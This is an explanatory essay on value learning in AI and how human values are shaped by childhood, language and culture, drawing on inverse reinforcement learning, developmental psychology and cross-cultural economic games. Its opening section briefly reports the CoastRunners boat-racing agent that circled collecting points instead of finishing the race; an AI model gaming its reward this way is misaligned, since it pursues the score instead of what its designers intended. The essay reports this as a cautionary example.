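# How Human Values Depend on Upbringing, Language and Society, and What This Means for Machines That Learn Them

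## What would it mean for a machine to learn human values?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine infers what people value from what they do, say, write or approve of. It is part of AI alignment, a wider field that aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. One reason to have machines learn values is that goals written by hand can go wrong in odd ways. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race, because the score did not quite match what the researchers wanted.

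People form their values in families, through particular languages, and among others who praise and blame them. Much of the work on value learning leaves this out, focusing on one person's choices at a time or on what a person would want with better information. Whether this omission leads a machine to learn the wrong thing depends partly on what "value" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

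### A tip in a restaurant

After an ordinary meal, a diner in Chicago leaves a $20 tip on a $100 bill. She has a preference for leaving the money over keeping it, whatever her reason. She may also value fair pay for people who wait on tables. A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or honouring across many situations and would give as a reason, so if she values fair pay, that should show up elsewhere, perhaps in how she votes. Tipping is also a social norm in Chicago, a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) finds much the same division in the social sciences, where values are abstract goals that hold across situations and norms are expectations that go with a particular setting or role.

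The American tipping norm depends on the type of establishment. Pew Research Center's *Tipping Culture in America* (2023) surveyed 11,945 US adults. Among those who eat at sit-down restaurants, 92% said they always or often tip there. The figure was 25% for coffee shops and 12% for restaurants without servers. Generosity alone does not explain so large a difference. The going rate has also risen, from 10% in Emily Post's 1922 etiquette book, which Pew quotes, to the 18% to 20% that guides now often advise. Post disapproved of the custom. "Tipping is undoubtedly a bad system," she wrote, "but it happens to be in force." She had a preference for tipping and a norm to follow, but her values, judging by that sentence, were against it. The Australian airline Qantas warns passengers that they cannot apply Australian standards in an American restaurant, and a traveller from Sydney who follows that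 advice has not changed her values.

### Working back from actions to reward

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is to the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies this function and the machine looks for actions that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way: the machine observes the actions and infers the reward function that best explains them. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the designers of such systems usually assume only that better actions are likelier. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version, which in simplified notation is:

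P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a))

Here P(a) is the chance that the person takes action a, R(a) is the reward she expects from it, and the sign between them means "is proportional to". β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose the diner tips nine times out of ten and β is 1. The odds of nine to one must then equal exp(R(tip) − R(no tip)), so the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The learner (the machine doing the inferring) has found out only that tipping is worth 2.2 units more to her than not tipping. If β were 2, the same behaviour would give a difference of 1.1. This is a simple example of the identification problem, which is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Real applications add up the reward over long sequences of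 actions, but the logic is the same.

Researchers now apply the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, collected 4,000 demonstration answers, half for adults and half for children. For each audience, they trained a simple classifier to tell the demonstrations from a small language model's own answers, using eight measured properties that included helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. The more an answer resembled a demonstration, the higher its reward. A model trained first by plain imitation and then on this reward beat the original model in 85.8% of the comparisons that had a winner, against 79.0% for imitation alone. The demonstrations therefore contain information that plain imitation misses. It is harder to say whether that information is about human values, because, despite the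 paper's title, the demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1, and a third model judged the results.

Demonstrations are one source of data among several. Ratings are the most common source in training language models. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict which they will pick. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that these comparisons fit the same scheme as demonstrations, as does pushing a robot away or switching it off. Each is a choice that a person makes because of some underlying reward, often without meaning to inform anyone. Developers can also state principles directly, as the AI company Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method, where a model judges answers against a written list. Text is another source, since a language model trains by predicting how a passage will continue,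 and a great deal of human writing is about what people admire or condemn. One group of researchers built a training corpus from Chinese laws and texts on morality.

### The isolated person and the idealised person

In the restaurant example, R belongs to one person and depends only on her own options. It includes neither the waiter nor any guess about what the waiter expects. This treats her as an isolated individual, as if her choices came only from private preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that alignment with a person's "reward" in this sense assumes preferences are static, complete, independent of context and asocial. The mathematics does not require these assumptions. A programmer could include other people's expectations in the description of the situation, so that a tip in Chicago and a tip in Sydney earn different rewards. But someone would have to know that the expectations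 matter and find a way to measure them, since a receipt records only the tip.

Designers turn to an idealised individual when they decide that actual behaviour is a poor guide, since people also make choices when they are tired or misinformed. Gabriel argues more generally that people could be mistaken, so a machine cannot become ethical just by learning from the choices they already make. He distinguishes six things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those inferred from choices), ideal preferences, interests and values. Ideal preferences are those of a hypothetical version of the person with more knowledge, time or consistency. The best-known proposal for aligning with them is coherent extrapolated volition, which would do so for humanity as a whole. Gabriel compares the six targets mainly for one person with one machine, then turns to groups.

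### What 94 papers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out how widespread such assumptions are. They began with four heavily cited papers on training models from human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. The table shows the main results and how often pairs of readers agreed on the corresponding questions.

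| What the paper does | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Names no group whose values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The last row is close to worthless because the two readers agreed only half the time. Agreement was also poor on the question that matters most here, whether a paper treats values as individual or collective. Readers gave the same answer 61% of the time, and the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, was 0.03. Smart and colleagues report that most papers took the individual approach, which may well be true, but their data support it weakly. They also put overall agreement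 at around 85%, but the plain average of the fifteen figures in their table is about 70%.

The four starting papers are all about learning from human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to talk about preferences, and 82% is probably too high for the field as a whole. Dönmez and Falenska instead searched for keywords in an archive of language-processing research from 2022 to 2025, and ended up with 281 papers. When their annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a system to, the most frequent label was "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska placed 75 papers, about a quarter, in a group that treats alignment as optimising for preferences, and found that those papers mostly model values and norms indirectly, through ratings. The two reviews counted different things, but both found that researchers often leave the central term undefined.

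Some of this is deliberate. In one of the 94 papers, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI explicitly assume that nobody needs to settle the philosophy of human values before aligning a very capable research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. That is defensible as a plan for avoiding catastrophe, but it does not justify saying that the model has learned human values. Another OpenAI team was careful about this and wrote that its procedure had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the people it hired to label answers and its own researchers.

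### Three ways for a value to depend on society

People who say that values depend on society can mean different things. The causal claim is that society formed the value. The conditional claim is that the behaviour lasts only while others expect it. The constitutive claim is that the value cannot be stated without referring to a social practice, as with being a good host or keeping a sabbath. All three can be true of the same person, and each creates a different problem for a machine trying to learn that person's values.

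The philosopher Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it too. She brushes her teeth whatever anyone else does, but she would not ask for a salary based on her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. People may not know that their preference is conditional. Someone who tells the truth out of habit may never have wondered what he would do among systematic liars, and may discover when asked that he would start lying. A reward function inferred from his behaviour among honest people would predict his behaviour well there, but not among liars.

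A norm can also shape behavior when the conduct it requires is never observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a report by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull about starving hunters among the Ik, who went out alone so that they would not have to share what they caught. A learner that followed them would record no sharing and might well infer that they liked solitude, when in fact they hunted alone because of the duty to share.

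The main source for the constitutive claim is Raz (2001). In *The Practice of Value*, he argues that some values, such as excellence in opera and close friendship, exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. He suggests that it makes little sense to think Haydn discovered a kind of excellence in the string quartet that had always existed unnoticed. Raz is not a relativist, because he holds that such a value applies everywhere once it exists. It can also outlive the practice, as the excellence of Greek tragedy has. A practice does not make everything people do in it good, since the practices that create friendship also create betrayal. Raz exempts the pleasures of the senses, the beauty of a sunset, freedom and the worth of persons from this dependence on social practices.

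A more modest version of Raz's point applies to how a learner describes behaviour. A camera in the home of someone who keeps the Jewish sabbath would record that nobody cooks, drives or touches a light switch from Friday evening to Saturday evening. A reward function defined in terms of stoves, cars and switches could match all of this and still fail on the Saturday when the same person drives a neighbour to hospital, which the sabbath rules allow in order to save a life. Although its inference may be flawless, the learner lacks the terms in which the value makes sense. The reward used by Wiliński and colleagues is limited in the same way, since it can only reflect what their eight chosen properties capture. A language model trained on text about sabbaths is in a better position, so this problem mostly affects systems whose designers choose the vocabulary in advance.

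The causal claim seems to pose less of a problem. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb the norms around them from infancy until these become part of their personality, after which they conform whatever others do. If he was right, a machine that correctly infers an adult's values has learned them, even if it doesn't know how they formed. But one person's values are a weak guide to those of strangers, because someone with a different upbringing would have given different data. The influences that formed a value may also go on to change it.

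Parsons' theory is not well supported as a general account of norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1969 study in which discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society wanted of them, and less on what they themselves thought right. People who marry or change jobs also pick up new norms far faster than slow absorption would allow. The theory may still fit moral rules that people hold unconditionally, and Bicchieri accepts that some social norms become part of a person's values, so that breaking them causes guilt. One diner may therefore tip because her parents brought her up to, and would do so anywhere, while another tips only where it is expected. A machine that observes them only in Chicago gets the same data from both.

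## How do children acquire values?

The diner who tips because of her upbringing learned to tip as a child, along with many other things that adults don't remember learning. Developmental psychologists study this learning by watching children share, asking them what is wrong and why, and testing babies too young to answer questions. The extent to which values are innate matters for machines that learn them. If people everywhere were born with the same values and kept them, a machine could look for those shared values and ignore upbringing. This approach would work less well the more children take their values from the people around them.

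### Babies and the hill

In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with large eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the babies the two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies saw the same pushes applied to an eyeless shape that never moved by itself, and showed no such preference. The first group seemed to like the help and not just the upward motion. Hamlin later described findings like these as evidence for an innate moral core.

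The largest attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce its result. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, pooled data from 37 laboratories on five continents through ManyBabies, a consortium for large infancy studies. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and the analysis included 567 of them. Among infants who saw a climber with a goal, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who saw an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

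This is strong evidence against the hill experiment's result at those ages, and weaker evidence against the general idea. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference among slightly older babies. It used a scene with a ball and measured where the babies looked. Looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach, and the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill. But the paper also lists five failed replications, and the babies it studied did not reliably evaluate characters who helped once and hindered another time.

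Even if infants do prefer helpers, the preference may not be moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests that babies may treat help as a sign of who cares about whom, which is useful information regardless of whether helping is good. Some other animals are also interested in generous individuals. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* reports that chimpanzees, orangutans and horses have preferred a generous person to a selfish one in experiments, while cats have not and the results for dogs are mixed. The hill experiments currently don't provide enough evidence to conclude that six-month-olds have values.

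Warneken and Tomasello found in 2006 that 18-month-olds would pick up an object that an adult had dropped and could not reach, without being asked or praised. *A construct divided* reviews such research and notes that mothers in several countries say their children begin to help between 14 and 17 months. The help already differs between countries. Peruvian and Indian toddlers helped mostly with household tasks, whereas Canadian mothers also counted a child's dressing himself or putting away his toys. Peruvian mothers thought helping came naturally, while Indian mothers took it as a sign that the child understood a need.

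### What makes an act wrong

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them to explain their judgments. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Jean Piaget played marbles with Swiss boys and asked them where the rules came from. The younger boys tended to think that the rules came from adults and couldn't be changed, even though they followed them loosely. By about ten or eleven, boys said that the players could change a rule if they all agreed. Piaget also told children about a boy who accidentally breaks fifteen cups when he opens a door, and another who breaks one cup while sneaking jam. Younger children often thought the boy who broke fifteen cups was naughtier, while older children judged each boy by what he had been trying to do. Piaget's explanation was that small children defer to adults, and that they learn what rules are for by arguing with their peers.

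Lawrence Kohlberg extended the method to adolescents. For his 1958 dissertation he interviewed 72 boys from the Chicago area, aged 10 to 16, about dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal a drug that he cannot afford and that his wife needs to survive. Kohlberg scored each boy's reasoning rather than his answer. Stage 1 reasoning is about punishment, stage 2 about what Heinz stands to gain, stage 3 about being a good husband in other people's eyes, and stage 4 about keeping the law for the sake of social order. At stage 5 a person judges the law by whether it protects rights that people would agree to, and at stage 6 by universal principles.

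Kohlberg held that everyone goes through these stages in the same order, though many people stop partway. He and his colleagues followed 58 of the boys for twenty years and found that they seldom skipped a stage or returned to an earlier one. Few reached stage 5, and Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the scoring manual for lack of cases. John Snarey, who reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries in 1985, found the early stages nearly everywhere but no stage 5 reasoning in traditional villages. The upper stages may describe how educated city people justify themselves, which is at least as likely an explanation as villagers reasoning less well than Chicagoans. Fluent speakers also score higher in the interviews, so the scores are a poor measure of small children's reasoning, since they may understand more than they can explain.

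Elliot Turiel, who had studied with Kohlberg, asked simpler questions, such as whether it would be all right to hit someone if there were no rule against it. Judith Smetana asked American preschoolers similar questions in 1981. Children as young as three tended to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that sitting in the wrong place at snack time was wrong only if there was a rule against it. Turiel and Donna Weston told children aged 5 to 11 about one school that allowed pupils to hit each other and another that allowed them to take their clothes off in the playground. Most accepted the school's right to permit undressing but not its right to permit hitting.

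Piaget had therefore underestimated small children, who do not treat all rules alike. Turiel thought that they work out the difference between moral rules and conventions for themselves. A child who gets hit cries, and anyone can see why hitting is bad, but nothing happens to a child who sits in the wrong place until an adult objects. On this view, children develop morality through social life without having to be taught it, and it should be much the same everywhere.

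In *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller disputed the claim that children everywhere distinguish moral rules from social conventions. They put 39 cases to children and adults in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, and in Chicago's Hyde Park. They asked how bad each act was, whether it would be all right to change the rule if most people wanted to, and whether the world would be better off if everyone followed it. In one case, an eldest son had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. Chicagoans saw nothing wrong with this, but Brahmans in Bhubaneswar, including the children, ranked it among the most serious offences and thought the rule against it could not be changed. The Indian participants treated hardly any of the cases as mere convention.

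Turiel and two colleagues replied that the disagreement was about facts. If a son can keep his father's soul from finding rest by eating chicken, then eating it injures someone, and Indians and Americans agree that injuring people is wrong. This is a good reply for that case, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a believer can usually name a harm. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias therefore asked about harm directly in 1993. They told 360 people in Brazil and Philadelphia, half of them children, about acts such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Many of the poorer participants, especially in the Brazilian city of Recife, said that nobody had suffered but that the act was still wrong, and would be wrong in other countries too.

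There is thus good evidence that children are sensitive to visible suffering from an early age, at least in America, but not that harm marks the boundary of morality everywhere. Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, go further and say it would be no embarrassment if a distinctively "moral" psychology turned out to be largely Western. A learner that drew the boundary where Americans do would treat the son's haircut as a local custom, like table manners, and so misunderstand something the people of Bhubaneswar care about a great deal.

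### Picking up a rule

A child has to learn from other people that a mourner should not cut his hair, because nobody works that out from seeing others cry. Children learn this in several ways.

The simplest way children acquire values is by imitation, and they imitate some people more readily than others. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which 14-month-old German babies copied speakers of their own language more readily than speakers of another. Theorists also propose a conformity bias towards what most others do and a prestige bias towards successful people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) explains. The number of people children see doing something does seem to matter. In one experiment reviewed in *Children adjust behavior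 in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025), children between four and eight gave more after watching several people give, but not after watching one person give several times.

Children also copy actions that have no effect, which psychologists call over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole at the top, which did nothing. With an opaque box, both species copied the poking. With a transparent box, which showed the stick hitting a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly left this step out, but the children kept doing it. This is an inefficient way to get the reward, but it makes sense as a way of learning a culture, because much of what adults do has no visible purpose. A child who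 copied only what visibly worked would not learn to say grace, for example. Over-imitation varies between societies. Researchers who tried a similar task with the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, found unusually little of it among the children.

Copying becomes something more like a rule when a child objects to others doing the task differently. Three-year-olds who have watched an adult perform a task will protest when a puppet does it another way, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" (Heyes, 2023, *Rethinking Norm Psychology*). One demonstration can be enough, even if the child hasn't seen anyone disapprove of doing it differently. The child apparently concludes from what one adult did that this is how the task should be done.

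Adults also correct children, in ways that vary from place to place. Lew-Levy and colleagues give examples involving sharing. San parents in the Kalahari encourage eight-month-olds who hold things out to others. The Nayaka of India send small children to deliver plates of food to other households. Aka caregivers may insult or hit a child who refuses to share, or withhold food. Among the BaYaka, foragers in the Republic of the Congo, adults rarely single out an offender. Instead, they blame a failed hunt on bad sharing, denounce selfishness in speeches to everybody, or satirise it by acting it out. When the researchers interviewed 66 adults from two villages, the BaYaka mostly said they had learned to share by observing and imitating, while their neighbours the Bandongo, who fish and farm, mostly said others had instructed them. These memories of childhood may partly reflect what each group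 believes about good parenting, but they fit the two groups' sharing norms. The BaYaka share with almost anyone who asks, while the Bandongo keep track of debts and of duties to particular relatives, which are harder to learn by watching.

No parent can demonstrate every case, so a child must also guess how far a rule extends. Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that people do this much as a good statistician would. Suppose a girl's parents scold her for making a mess. They might hold a narrow rule, "don't make a mess", or a broad one, "don't make a mess or leave one lying there". Say there are four common ways of making a mess and four of leaving someone else's. The narrow rule then covers four kinds of violation and the broad rule eight. If her parents scold all violations equally often, the probability of each rule after n scoldings that fit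 it is

P(rule | scoldings) ∝ P(rule) × (1 / number of violations the rule covers)ⁿ

After three scoldings, all for making messes, the last term is 1/64 for the narrow rule and 1/512 for the broad one. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, the odds are now eight to one in favor of the narrow rule, a probability of 89%. If her parents cared about messes left lying around, they would probably have scolded her for leaving one by now. A single scolding for walking past her brother's spilled milk would eliminate the narrow rule.

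Nichols and colleagues taught adults invented rules by example. When every example of a violation was something a person had done, the adults tended to infer that the rule forbade doing it but not allowing it. The researchers also looked at transcripts of parents talking to children and found that almost all the corrections were about something a child had done, and hardly any about something a child had let happen. That could explain why people so often think it worse to do harm than to allow it, even if the distinction is not innate. But the argument assumes that parents had occasion to scold children for both. If a girl's brother never spilled anything, her parents had no chance to scold her for allowing a spill, so she can't infer from their silence that the rule permits it. The experiments also tested only adults, and a three-year-old may not reason this way.

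Older children generalise from the examples they see. Schroeder and colleagues gave 99 children from the Boston area, aged nine to eleven, a slideshow tour of an invented "Neighborhood X". Half saw residents doing things like cleaning up graffiti, and half saw them spraying it. The researchers then asked how many people there would do each of five things, including recycling and keeping a parcel meant for another house. Three of the five had not appeared in the slides, but children who took the pleasant tour expected better conduct on those too. Children who expected better conduct in Neighborhood X also gave more to another child said to live there. The change did not carry over to a later task in which the children could help the experimenters. The norms of their own neighbourhoods best predicted how they behaved in that task. Because the change followed only a few minutes of slides, it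 was an adjustment to a social norm rather than a new value.

### Eight societies and one sharing game

Most of the children in the studies described so far lived in rich Western cities. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports one experiment run in eight very different places.

| People and place | Adults | Children | Children's ages |
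|---|---|---|---|
| Germans, Berlin | 32 | 111 | 4–13 |
| Argentinians, La Plata | 29 | 133 | 4–13 |
| Americans, Phoenix | 37 | 176 | 4–12 |
| Indians, Pune | 30 | 155 | 4–13 |
| Wichí, settled hunter-gatherers, Argentina | 30 | 87 | 6–13 |
| Shuar, farmers and hunters, Ecuador | 20 | 58 | 6–15 |
| Tanna islanders, farmers and hunters, Vanuatu | 52 | 81 | 5–13 |
| Hadza, foragers, Tanzania | 25 | 32 | 7–17 |

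Each of the 255 adults and 833 children chose between two trays. One tray held two rewards for the chooser and none for another person, and the other held one reward for each. The other person was real but absent and anonymous. The rewards were usually sweets or stickers for children and money for adults. Before choosing, everyone watched a short video of a local adult thinking aloud about the trays. In one version, the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong. In another, the adult said the reverse, and in a neutral version, the adult said that both choices were OK.

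All the adults saw the neutral video, after which 54% of the Americans shared, compared with a fifth of the Shuar and the Hadza. Everywhere except among the Hadza, the researchers then showed the adults the other two videos and asked which was more correct. People who preferred the generous video were more likely to have shared. So were people who lived among others who preferred it, even after House and colleagues controlled for each person's own answer. They conclude that local norms influence people beyond their personal convictions. This is plausible, but it depends on comparing seven societies, and the estimate is imprecise (0.46 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.93). A single either-or question is also a crude measure of conviction. If it misses part of what a person believes, their neighbours' average answer may partly capture the rest, making the effect of personal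 belief look like social influence.

As children who saw the neutral video got older, their choices became more like those of local adults. This link began to appear at about age eight and was reliable from about ten. Older children in Pune and on Tanna were exceptions. They shared less than the adults did, perhaps because adults there disagreed about which video was right and gave the children no clear standard to follow.

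In six of the societies, other children saw the generous or the selfish video. The generous one made them substantially more likely to share and the selfish one less likely, and the effect became reliable at around six to eight. House and colleagues say that this responsiveness develops similarly across societies. Their best model used the same pattern for every society, but it fitted better than a version that let the pattern differ by only slightly more than the margin of error. The evidence that responsiveness grows with age is weaker. A model in which it did not change with age fitted almost as well, and children in Berlin and Phoenix already responded at four. For those two cities, Silk and House oversimplify when they write in *How to become good*, a popular account of the study, that very young children were largely unaffected by the videos.

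Three-year-olds already correct puppets, probably because this requires no sacrifice. Following a norm that does require one can take until eight or ten. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (House, Kanngiesser et al., 2020) cites a Boston experiment in which three- and four-year-olds thought they should give away about 43% of their stickers but gave 13%. By seven or eight, children gave what they said they should. Inferring the younger children's values from their choices would therefore give a different answer from asking them, though both answers would be partly right.

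Later work mostly supports the timing. *How cultural norms shape childhood development* (2026) describes a Boston College study that tested over 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Ecuador on fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty. Younger children tended to be self-interested, while older ones tended to follow local norms. In the punishment study by House and colleagues, which had more mixed results, 603 children aged 4 to 14 in the same six societies could give up a token to take one away from somebody who had been selfish. Children everywhere began to do this in middle childhood, but videos about whom to punish influenced them in only some societies.

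Adolescence seems to add practice more than new rules. Lew-Levy and colleagues expected BaYaka and Bandongo children to learn to share within their own group before learning to share with the other group, because adolescents are the ones who hire each other for hunting trips and collect debts for their parents. But in the sharing game, children had learned both norms by middle childhood. American teenagers start to dispute what the rules cover. In Smetana's later research, parents tended to see an untidy bedroom as a matter of convention, while teenagers saw it as a personal matter.

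Experiences in these years can have lasting effects. House and colleagues cite a study of children who had lived through civil war. Those exposed between ages 7 and 12 later shared much more equally, and the effect seemed to persist into adulthood, but exposure between 3 and 6 made no such difference. The children were not randomly assigned to exposure, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, the same events affect a person's values differently depending on when they happen, and observing adult behaviour alone would not reveal that history.

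### Is the ability to learn norms itself learned?

All sides in this debate agree that children learn most of the content of their norms from other people, but they disagree about which mental abilities children use to do so.

Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed in 2011 that humans have an evolved "norm psychology", a set of mechanisms for detecting, adopting and enforcing a group's rules. Once our ancestors depended on culture, they argued, those who quickly worked out the local rules did better than those who kept breaking them, so natural selection favoured minds that expected rules. Michael Tomasello also gives evolution a large role, but he starts from cooperation. He argues that humans evolved to form joint goals, and that at around three a child begins to think of a group as "we" and of its norms as how we do things. The evidence for an evolved capacity is that norms exist in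 every known society, that children respond to them early and often without teaching, and that people follow them even when they have nothing to gain, as when they tip in a restaurant they will never visit again.

Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, accepts most of these observations but rejects the conclusion. She divides the capacity into two parts. One consists of learning processes that humans share with many animals, such as repeating what brings rewards. These are genetically inherited but did not evolve for norms. For example, years of approval for tipping could make it feel right even in an unfamiliar town. The other part is explicit thinking about what one must or may do, which she considers a "cognitive gadget". She argues that children build it from their growing ability to reason and to think about minds, during conversation and other social contact, and that each generation passes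 it on much as it passes on reading.

The findings from the eight societies fit both accounts. An evolved programme would produce a similar pattern of development across societies, but so would adults in all these places correcting children and talking to them about rules. The early response in Berlin and Phoenix fits Heyes's account slightly better, since House and colleagues suggest that adults there may push small children harder to do as they are told. A defender of norm psychology can reply that experience only triggers a mechanism that is already there. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reviews research on sharing and finds "marked selfishness in early childhood", with some children sharing less than some apes. This is a problem for Tomasello's version, in which small children are natural cooperators, but less so for a theory that says only that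 they learn rules quickly.

To distinguish the theories, Heyes proposes a poverty-wealth scheme. If children can handle norms that their limited experience could not have prepared them for, that supports an inherited mechanism. If their skill increases with the richness of their experience, that supports a gadget. Programmes that make children more generous do not settle the question, because both sides expect teaching to affect the content of norms. A better experiment would give some children months of extra practice in discussing arbitrary rules, then test how fast they learned unrelated new ones. Heyes should predict a large gain, and Chudek and Henrich a small one. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign offer a natural comparison, since they grow up with plenty to watch but little conversation. Psychologists have already used this comparison to study how children come to understand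 false beliefs.

Another useful test would compare how well children remember norms and equally complicated facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposed bias that makes information about norms easier to remember than other information about behaviour. If toddlers showed this bias before they had much practice with rules, a specialised mechanism would look more likely. If it appeared only later, and was strongest where adults talk about rules a lot, Heyes would have the better case. If she is right, parents and teachers "create in each new generation mental processes that can grasp the rules", and a society could in principle stop doing so.

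## How much do values differ between societies?

If children learn most of their norms from other people, adults in different societies should behave differently, as they did in the sharing game that House and colleagues ran. Researchers have measured these differences with games played for money, stories about wrongdoing and large surveys. The apparent size of the differences depends a good deal on whether one compares the averages of societies or individual people.

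### Splitting money in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous second player. Each gets the proposed share if the second player accepts, and neither gets anything if she refuses. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. University students most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

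Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Jerusalem and Ljubljana had all played the game in much the same way. But in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, and they offered 26% on average, compared with 48% among UCLA students playing by the same rules. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports a follow-up in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with 564 pairs of players and stakes worth at least a day's wages. The table shows six of these societies.

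| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia made the highest average offer, 58%. Proposers did not commonly offer the bare minimum in any of the 15 societies.

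An offer in the ultimatum game depends on both the proposer's generosity and what the proposer thinks the other player will refuse. The Hadza refused 43% of offers of 20% or less, and their average offer was close to the one that would have earned a proposer the most. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, they gave 20%. The Tsimane made similar offers in the ultimatum game but never refused one, and they were more generous as dictators, giving 32%.

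Players also brought local customs into the games. The Orma, herders in Kenya, played a public goods game, in which each player puts money into a common pot and the experimenter increases the total and divides it equally. They recognised this as a *harambee*, a village collection for something like a school or road, and gave 58% on average. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma gave more in this game but not in the ultimatum game, so they seem to have followed a rule specific to harambees. In the ultimatum game, the Au and their neighbours the Gnau often refused offers of more than half. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, who may demand repayment at a bad time. A machine given only the payoffs might wrongly infer that the Au dislike money.

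It is unclear what counts as a society here. The Quichua and Achuar of one Ecuadorian community intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. Torguud Mongols and Kazakhs played similarly despite their very different histories. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% and those in smaller camps 27%, although people move between camps constantly.

Henrich and his colleagues ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperation outside the family, and by a combination of market trade, settlement size and political complexity. Together the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variance in the groups' average offers, though the study could not establish cause. But a player's group accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers.

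### Punishing the generous

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a longer public goods game, of ten rounds, with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four and received 20 tokens each per round. Each token a student put in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 between them. Each student would finish a round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if no one contributed. In a second ten-round version, students saw what the others had contributed and could then spend a token to take three away from any of them.

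Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed 10 tokens on average and students in Boston 9.3. With punishment, the average rose to 18 in Boston but stayed about the same in Muscat, at 9.9. Students in both cities punished people who gave less than they did. But in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, many students also punished people who gave as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Much of it was probably revenge, because students did more of it after being punished in the previous round.

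These results suggest that people with similar inclinations can behave very differently once they start reacting to one another. A machine that observed only the rounds with punishment would infer that Boston students cared far more about their groups than Muscat students did, but the rounds without punishment don't support that. We also can't learn much about whole nations from about 70 undergraduates per city.

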